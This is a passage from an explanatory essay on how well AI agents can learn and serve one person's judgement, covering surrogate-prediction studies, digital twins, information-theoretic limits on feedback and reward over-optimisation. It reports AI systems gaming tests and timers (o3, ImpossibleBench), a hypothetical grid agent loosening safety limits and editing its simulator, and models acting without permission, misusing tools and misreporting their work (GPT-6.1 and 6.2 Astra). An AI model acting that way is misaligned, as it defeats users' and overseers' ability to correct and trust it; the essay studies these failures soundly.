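Information can also go to the person instead of the agent, and it can change the judgement that the agent is supposed to track. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors often misdiagnose patient treatment preferences* describes a study of men with benign prostate disease. After they learned that surgery could cause sexual dysfunction, 40% fewer of them preferred it. An agent that had followed their first answers would have sent many of them for an operation they would soon have rejected.

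### Telling surrogates what the patient wants

Information about the person should help most, if the agent uses it. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates who have discussed treatment with a patient often agree with her more than surrogates who haven't. But most of that evidence compares pairs at a single point in time, and families that discuss treatment may have been more alike to begin with. *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* raises the similar possibility that partners predict each other well because people in general want much the same things.

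Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random which pairs will talk. In a trial with older patients published in 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues gave some surrogates their patient's advance directive, and had some of them discuss it with the patient too. Neither step made the surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate. In a smaller trial by Matheis-Kraft and Roberto, 30 older women discussed their values with their surrogates and 30 did not. The pairs who had talked agreed significantly more on only 3 of 30 hypothetical decisions, and chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

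A later trial in Portugal was slightly more encouraging. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* reports on 58 pairs of palliative care patients and caregivers. In one group, a doctor led an open discussion of the patient's written preferences. A month later, agreement between caregivers and patients had improved on 8 of 12 questions in that group, compared with 3 of 12 in the control group. The differences were not statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

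Such conversations may achieve so little partly because people take in new information about someone they know well and then don't use it. In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) gave people feedback about another person's attitudes to particular products. The predictors took in the feedback, but when they knew the other person well, they relied instead on their existing beliefs about that person, which were less informative. Familiarity could therefore make predictions worse. A husband who has long thought of his wife as cautious may listen carefully when she says she would risk an operation, and a month later predict that she would refuse it.

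### Imagining and asking

People often try to understand someone by imagining themselves in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people whether this would help on various tests of understanding, and about two-thirds expected that it would. In 24 experiments, doing so did not consistently improve accuracy, and overall it slightly reduced it. It sometimes made people rely less on their own opinions, but they relied instead on something no better.

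In the 25th experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any method they liked. Some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking for the partner's opinions on all 20 statements, or on half of them.

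| What the predictor did | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate of how many were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Imagining another person's situation gives the predictor no new information about that person. If a woman changed her mind about something last week and didn't tell her husband, he could picture her whole day in detail and still predict her old opinion.

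Asking helped, but only with the statements the couple had discussed. The researchers had deliberately chosen statements on which people's opinions were unrelated, and they note that closely connected opinions would have given different results. If a patient talks about breathing machines, her daughter may learn something about her mother's views on feeding tubes, but probably not whether her mother would rather die at home. This may also help explain why discussing a patient's general values had poor results.

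Even the predictors who had asked about everything predicted the exact answer for fewer than half of the statements, partly because they had to turn a spoken remark into a number. Across all the groups, predictors thought they had got about 14 answers right when they had got about 6, and those who thought they had done well were hardly more accurate than the rest. A relative's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has learned what the patient wants.

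### Digital twins

Developers can give a language model much more information about a person than anyone could collect in five minutes. A digital twin is a model that uses a person's real answers to predict their answers to new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins that researchers have built from anything between a few demographic facts and hundreds of answers per person. Researchers usually put this information in the model's prompt, although some train models on large collections of people's responses instead.

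A set of twins can be accurate about a group but wrong about its members, for example by predicting the right number of yes answers but for the wrong people. That may be enough for a company that wants to know how many customers would buy a product, but someone who wants an agent to act for her needs a twin that is accurate about her in particular.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini predicted individual answers with an average accuracy of 71.7% across 17 tasks. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also compared this accuracy with how consistently people answered when the questions were repeated. The twins' accuracy was 87.7% of people's own consistency, which implies that people were about 82% consistent.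 The researchers tried more than a dozen ways of building the twins, with similar results.

A test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) suggests that the twins' accuracy in that comparison depends little on detailed information about each person. Twins given rich data about a person had an average accuracy of 0.748, while twins given only demographic details had 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629. If people's consistency is about 0.82, even random answers are 77% as accurate as people are about themselves.

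This measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses, which helps explain the high scores. If people's true answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.75 without any information about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* therefore also measures the correlation between twins' answers and people's answers across participants, which gives no credit to a model that gives everyone the same answer.

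*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar problem in tests where models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires, in some cases from text those people had written. Many models had small errors on average because their predictions stayed close to typical scores. Such predictions are most wrong for people with unusually high or low scores. The evidence that a model responded to individuals was most convincing for GPT-4, but only in some cases.

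GPT-4 and GPT-4.1-mini are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may infer more from the same answers. The type of question probably matters too. GPT-4 improved as it saw more of the simulated patients' choices between kidneys, but those choices were the same type as the ones it had to predict. Hundreds of answers about personality and prices may contain little information about an unrelated question, just as half of the statements gave the couples no information about the other half.

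### Feedback as a narrow channel

Even an agent that uses information perfectly can learn only what the person conveys. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats a person's feedback as a communication channel with limited capacity. What she wants first becomes a judgement in her mind, and then a signal such as a rating. The agent sees only the signal and the public facts of the case. She may lose information at either stage, because she hasn't worked out what she wants or can't express it. The amount that gets through can't exceed the smaller of the two stages' capacities, so a more detailed feedback form won't help someone who hasn't made up her mind.

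Cao then works out how much error this makes unavoidable. Suppose there are M equally likely things she might want, and an action that is right for one of them is wrong for all the others. If the feedback conveys at most C bits about which one it is, a result from information theory called Fano's inequality implies that

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities, log₂ M is 10. The agent will be wrong at least 60% of the time if her feedback conveys 3 bits, and at least 30% of the time if it conveys 6. To reduce the error rate to 10%, her feedback has to convey at least 8 bits. Choosing between two responses conveys at most 1 bit, so she would have to make at least eight choices about the decision at hand.

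Cao concludes that collecting more labelled examples can't lower this floor. That is true in the model, where each example concerns a new case and what she wants is different each time. Other examples can teach the agent how to interpret her signals, but they don't add information about what she wants in the present case. If what she wants stays the same, as it did for the woman who always preferred the fast train, each order adds information and the agent can get below the floor for a single order. The proof also assumes that the facts of the case don't help predict which of the M possibilities she wants. The limit is therefore most serious for wishes that change from case to case in ways the facts don't predict.

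The paper also uses the same capacity to derive an upper limit on the error. This limit is less useful because it can exceed 100% once the feedback conveys about 2.9 bits per case.

If developers keep training a model after it has learned everything useful in the feedback, it may start to learn incidental patterns in how people give feedback. For example, if tired raters favour longer answers, the model may learn to write longer answers. Cao suggests that this could help explain sycophancy. This is plausible, but Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work, so nobody can yet say how close current systems are to the limit.

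### Agreeing about many things

A person who wants an agent to share her view on many questions has to convey more still. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much N parties, who may be people or AI systems, must communicate to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The parties have different information and initial beliefs about which state they are in, and they exchange messages about the value they expect. They agree when, with high probability, the expectations of any two parties differ by at most ε on every objective.

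Nayebi proves that in the worst case they have to exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, however intelligent and rational they are. Ten times as many objectives require ten times as many bits, and ten parties require 25 times as many as two. Greater precision is cheaper, since reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the number. The formula leaves out a constant, so it shows how the cost grows but not what it would be for any particular person and AI.

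Perfectly rational parties can always reach agreement eventually. Nayebi describes a method that takes at most on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The parties spend the first part of the conversation finding a set of initial beliefs they can share. For one person, one AI and one objective with a million possible states, the first term alone comes to 4 million, again leaving out a constant. No person could send that many messages.

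Parties with limited computing power do worse. If they have to learn each other's beliefs by sampling, they may never come across a rare situation on which they disagree. When their beliefs differ only about something with a probability of one in a million, they may need around a million samples to find it. Nayebi's proof shows that some rare situations will go unchecked. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by some measure without doing what people wanted, is inevitable when there are very many possible states. But an AI would also need a tendency to exploit the unchecked situations. Nayebi advises developers to agree on a few objectives and concentrate their checks on situations where a mistake would be dangerous. This advice doesn't depend on reward hacking being inevitable.

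The bounds on the communication needed describe the worst case. A real person's objectives may overlap enough that agreement takes much less communication. A patient who wants to keep working probably also wants to stay out of hospital, so an agent that learns one has learned something about the other. An AI trained on human text also starts with a lot of information about people in general, so it would need to learn from the patient mainly how she differs.

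The model's other assumptions make agreement easier. The parties report their expectations honestly, revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and know what each of them could learn in every possible state. Nayebi presents the model as a best case because real people and AI systems could find agreement harder.

Agreement in this model also doesn't require the AI to adopt the person's view. Two rational parties may both change their minds as they learn from each other, and a patient who learns that surgery means four days in hospital instead of a month is better off for it. But the definition compares only their final expectations, so an adviser who kept pressing his client until she believed his figure would satisfy it as well as one who had listened to her.

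## What more intelligence changes

Intelligence here means skill at achieving whatever an agent aims at. It includes prediction, planning and searching through options, but not the choice of aim. More intelligence makes an adviser who wants to serve his client more useful to her, partly because he gets better at working out what to ask her. It also makes an adviser who wants her to hold too much in stocks better at making that happen. Many agents fall between these two, aiming at something that usually matches what the person wants. More intelligence lets them reach unusual outcomes, where achieving their aim may not give the person what they want.

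### Choosing by an imperfect score

Take an agent that writes n drafts of a letter for a woman, scores them and sends the one with the highest score. A larger n is a crude stand-in for more intelligence, because it lets the agent find drafts that score higher. If the score and the letter's value to her are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ, the chosen draft is better than an average one by

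ρ · mₙ

standard deviations, where mₙ is the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

If the score is her value plus an independent error of the same size, ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Choosing from 10 drafts gains her 1.09 standard deviations, and from 1,000, 2.29. More intelligence always helps in this case, but with diminishing returns, since choosing from 100 times as many drafts only roughly doubles the gain.

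If the correlation is zero, writing more drafts doesn't help her, and if it is negative, more drafts make the result worse for her. A score based on what readers in general like might have a correlation of −0.3 with what she likes, perhaps because most readers enjoy a chatty style that she can't stand. The best of 10 drafts by that score would be 0.46 standard deviations worse for her than a random one, and the best of 1,000 would be 0.97 worse, so the same improvement in the agent that helps most readers would harm her.

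### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one draft in 1,000 fools the scorer and gets a bonus so large and variable that it alone decides which draft wins. Good drafts are no more likely to get the bonus than bad ones. If no draft fools the scorer, the woman gains as much as before. If any does, the winner is on average no better than a random draft.

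| Drafts | Gain with normal errors | Gain if one draft in 1,000 fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

An agent that writes 100 drafts hardly suffers from the flaw. One that writes 10,000 is almost certain to find it.

When developers train a language model to score well on a learned reward, they usually penalise it for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the original to produce each one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this safeguard can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. With light-tailed errors, relaxing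 the penalty lets the best model become arbitrarily useful. With heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

The penalty fails because a model can greatly raise its average score by changing its behaviour very rarely. If the chance of a scoring error larger than t is 1/t², one output in a trillion has an error above a million. Suppose a new model produces such outputs one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 2,000, but its divergence from the original is only 0.02, about a tenth of the divergence from generating two outputs and keeping the higher-scoring one. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the new model's outputs are no better on average.

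Kwa and colleagues examined reward models whose errors seemed to be light-tailed, so this failure may not affect those models. But they warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world and that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

### Leaving out something she cares about

A score without random error can also mislead an agent if it omits part of what the person wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most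 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.5 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is 15. The system can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 2.8 each, which brings the total to 18.6. To raise them further, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. The total keeps rising until all four are at 5, when it reaches 20. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

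Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, under two conditions, an agent that optimises any fixed objective with a missing attribute will eventually make the person worse off without limit. The first condition is, roughly, that a world pushed too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. If none can, as in the example, the loss is limited.

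They also consider two remedies. The first is to require the agent to leave the attributes missing from its objective as they were, so that every improvement in the objective is a real improvement for the person. In the example, the total would stop at 18.6. This is hard in practice because the designer would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to change the objective at regular intervals, for example by adding well-being once it has begun to suffer. The agent's outputs then depend on what she thinks of the results so far.

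### Why competence can be more dangerous than incompetence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much an agent has to know about what someone wants before it can safely be made highly capable. In their model, a designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for every outcome. The agent can't see this reward, but it knows exactly how its environment works and finds a policy that maximises the expected value of a proxy.

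The proxy is a consequentialist objective, meaning that it scores only outcomes. With such an objective, a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Developers can instead score the AI's actions, as they do when they train it to imitate people, but then the AI is less likely to find methods that nobody has thought of.

They compare an agent that doesn't know how to do anything with one that doesn't know what to aim for. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network has what they call an uninformed policy. It will probably fall over and stay there. It achieves nothing, but it also does no great harm, because producing an extreme outcome, good or bad, takes skill.

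A superintelligent robot might try to maximise an uninformed objective, such as the score that an untrained neural network gives to the robot's camera images. The images with the highest scores may look nothing like the world we know, and the robot would rearrange the world to produce them. Its objective contains no more information about what people want than the other robot's policy did, but this robot is far more dangerous because it can achieve its objective.

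Marklund and colleagues call the expected reward from the best uninformed policy the contemporary value, V₀, because it represents life before anyone deploys the AI. They call the expected reward from maximising the best uninformed objective the primordial value, V̄. In the situations they have in mind, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, set somewhere between the two. How bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic therefore depends on the choice of V†. If V† equalled V₀, any loss compared with the present would count.

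Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid carries on as before, and if it makes random changes, it will struggle even to write code that the company accepts. But suppose a highly capable agent has to reduce the number of outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a much larger blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks once she knew about them, but they argue that there are too many others to rule out in advance.

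### How much a safe objective has to contain

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy r̂ must contain about the true reward r* if a fully capable agent is to reach the safety threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

- I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length about what she wants needs at least this many bits.
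- p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.
- V† is the safety threshold. V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed objective. Together, V̄ + σ̄/2 forms a baseline for an agent with no idea what the designer wants.
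- D measures how far the threshold is from the baseline: D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is available only one time in a million, the proxy has to contain at least 2.3 million bits about what the designer wants.

A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and each outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million lists. Only one list will be attainable, and the designer has to write the objective before anyone knows which. The agent will bring about the outcome on that list that the objective ranks highest. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the objective needs about 2.33 bits of information for each of the million lists.

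A file of about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, could hold 2.3 million bits. But if each choice between two responses provides one bit, a person choosing every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 800 days to provide that many. A company can collect choices from many people faster, but it would learn mostly what people in general want.

The minimum depends mainly on attainability. Reducing the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises the minimum only to about 9 million bits, whereas reducing attainability to one in a trillion raises it to 2.3 trillion bits. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. The terabyte figure seems too high. Describing everything that happens in an outcome may take terabytes, but D depends on how many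 bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which is small unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

### Two assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how someone feels about one outcome doesn't help predict how they feel about the rest. But people's preferences are related. A patient who hates one outcome because it is painful will hate many others for the same reason.

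Marklund and colleagues' second theorem covers a simple form of generalisation. Outcomes fall into known groups. Those in the same group share a reward, and rewards are independent only between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining an outcome in the most attainable group. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments.

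The minimum depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a group are attainable together or independently. For groups of a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million, the minimum is still 2.3 million bits if all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group 63% of the time, and the minimum falls below 4 bits. Groups that reflect what a person cares about, such as all the ways a patient could recover without much pain, may be broad enough that some outcome in them is nearly always attainable. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

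The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so she has to prepare for a million lists when only one will matter. If the agent could first find out which list was attainable and then ask about that one, she would need to give it far less information.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that this kind of online learning might reduce the risk without giving up capability. The designer could comment on what she sees the agent do, the agent could ask her about outcomes it was unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what she wants. Their theorem doesn't cover any of this, and they hope others will study when such learning prevents catastrophe. They also point out that companies often deploy AI systems with their parameters frozen after training. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise an objective while people use it,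 though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did.

### The benefits of limited capability

Their third theorem shows that a poor objective can still be useful to an agent with limited capability. The agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policy),

where the starting policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the agent close to that starting policy, and a large one lets it pursue the proxy wherever it leads.

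They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some λ let the agent do better than V₀. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. At that setting, the agent beats both the robot that falls over and the fully capable agent that causes a catastrophe. Similarly, the agent that wrote drafts did better with 100 drafts than with 10 or 10,000.

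The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. A designer with a particular proxy would still have to find out how much capability is safe with it, and she might not notice that she had exceeded that limit until the agent did something harmful. Limiting capability also limits what the agent can achieve for her.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the effect of optimising learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every output would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model to score well on one of them. The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

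For an agent that picks the best of n outputs, they found that the large model's score followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared at twice that distance. If the peak came at n = 10, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 740. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, had later and higher peaks.

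Gao and colleagues also compared language models of two sizes. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but it didn't over-optimise more than the smaller one when both had moved equally far from their starting points. So a flawed reward doesn't have to do more harm in a more capable model, if developers limit how far the model moves. Without that limit, a more capable agent could move further.

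In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues prove that picking whichever of n outputs scores highest on an imperfect reward can give worse results when n is large. To prevent this decline, they propose a method that is more cautious about outputs whose scores are uncertain, and prove that its performance doesn't get worse as n grows.

Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests, and models can exploit the checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that when OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster, it sometimes interfered with the timer or found the stored answer instead. When METR asked o3 whether the user would have wanted this, it said no ten times out of ten. So o3 could correctly report what the user would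 think, but this didn't stop it from doing something else.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) measures how often models cheat by giving them coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one version of the benchmark. Stricter instructions almost eliminated its cheating on one set of tasks but had much less effect on another. Part of the problem was therefore that the models didn't treat cheating as something the user would object to, and a user can sometimes correct this by stating the objection.

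### Whether abler models make more consistent mistakes

If a more intelligent agent pursues the wrong aim, we would expect it to err in the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving AI models the same task repeatedly and dividing their errors into a part that stays the same across attempts and a part that varies. It defines incoherence as the varying part's share of the total error.

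The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors were. The effect of model size depended on the experiment. Larger models tended to make more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were often at least as incoherent as those of smaller models. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

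Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that is varying rather than consistent, so it can rise even when both kinds of error fall. If the consistent part falls from 4 to 0.5 and the varying part from 2 to 0.5, incoherence rises from a third to a half, although the model has become much more reliable. The measure also doesn't show how much damage the remaining consistent errors do. An agent that makes varied mistakes about most things could still reliably exploit one flaw in its objective.

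Someone who relies on the agent can reduce varying errors by running it several times and taking the average or the most common answer, but repetition doesn't help with consistent errors. If the agent always assumes that she wants what most people want, asking it a hundred times will only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but less reliable at keeping to what users had authorised. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it would continue without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about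 what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. This trade-off could connect the two changes, because a model that developers reward for getting past obstacles may learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. That is only a possible explanation, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

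The models before and after it don't show a steady decline. OpenAI had found the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, better at staying within its authorised scope than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI described this as its most capable model for complex professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

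All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests, which may be getting harder to interpret. The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Because of this, thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and thinks an unchanged score may hide a decline.

A user can correct an agent that oversteps if she finds out about it. But if the agent leaves obstacles out of its report and writes that everything went to plan, her judgement can be sound and still have no effect on what the agent does next.

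### Whether intelligence leads to good aims

So far we have assumed that the agent's aim is fixed and that intelligence only helps the agent reach it. Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent agent would develop good aims on its own. The usual argument is that there are moral truths, that a very intelligent agent would discover them much as it discovers mathematical ones, and that anyone who recognises a moral truth is moved to act on it.

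Several philosophers have defended parts of this. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer agree with Henry Sidgwick that reason can show that one person's good matters no more than another's. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that people who knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully and were free from distorting influences would largely agree about what matters.

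Agreement about morality would not be enough, because an agent could hold the right moral beliefs and not act on them. David Hume thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act and only helps us get what we already want. On his view, an agent could know every moral truth and be indifferent to all of them. o3's behaviour fits Hume's view better than the hopeful one, although giving a correct answer about what a user wants is very different from understanding morality.

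Nick Bostrom stated the opposing view in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so the thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths. An agent devoted to making paperclips might be unreasonable in some deeper sense and still be extremely good at making them.

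Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't predict which aims real AI systems will have. Developers don't choose aims at random, and a system trained on human writing and human feedback may be much more likely to have some aims than others. The thesis only rules out relying on intelligence to give a system good aims.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that arguments about dangerous AI use the word "intelligence" in two ways. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis holds only for the narrower skill of reaching given goals. An agent with general intelligence could also think about whether its goals were worth having.

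More intelligence could lead an agent to reconsider its goals, but thinking about a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to keep its present goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops pursuing them. If an agent that only wanted to make paperclips considered becoming a doctor, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. People do sometimes abandon their aims after reflection, perhaps because their aims conflict and they also want to act for good reasons. An AI trained on human writing might resemble them in this. Convergence with a person's judgement is therefore most plausible for agents that already care about doing what is right, and it offers little protection from other agents.

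### Moral truth and one person's judgement

Even if all intelligent agents converged on moral truth, their decisions might not match what a particular person wants. Suppose she and a stranger both need a kidney, only one is available, and the stranger would benefit slightly more. An impartial agent would give it to the stranger. She may well want an agent that argues her case, as a lawyer would, and it would be normal to want that.

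Such an agent might serve her interests better than her own judgement does. If moral truth includes the truth about what makes a life go well, the agent would know what was good for her even where she was mistaken. It would presumably also know whether it should overrule her, since that is a moral question too. But even if it was right to overrule her, it would be departing from her judgement. If Parfit was right, she might come to agree with the agent under ideal conditions, but that doesn't make the agent's view hers now.

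Many decisions also have no single right answer for everyone. Knowing the moral truth would at most let an agent conclude that the choice between surgery and radiotherapy should depend on the patient's preference. An agent with perfect moral knowledge but no information about the patient's own view still can't exceed the ceiling without tracking.
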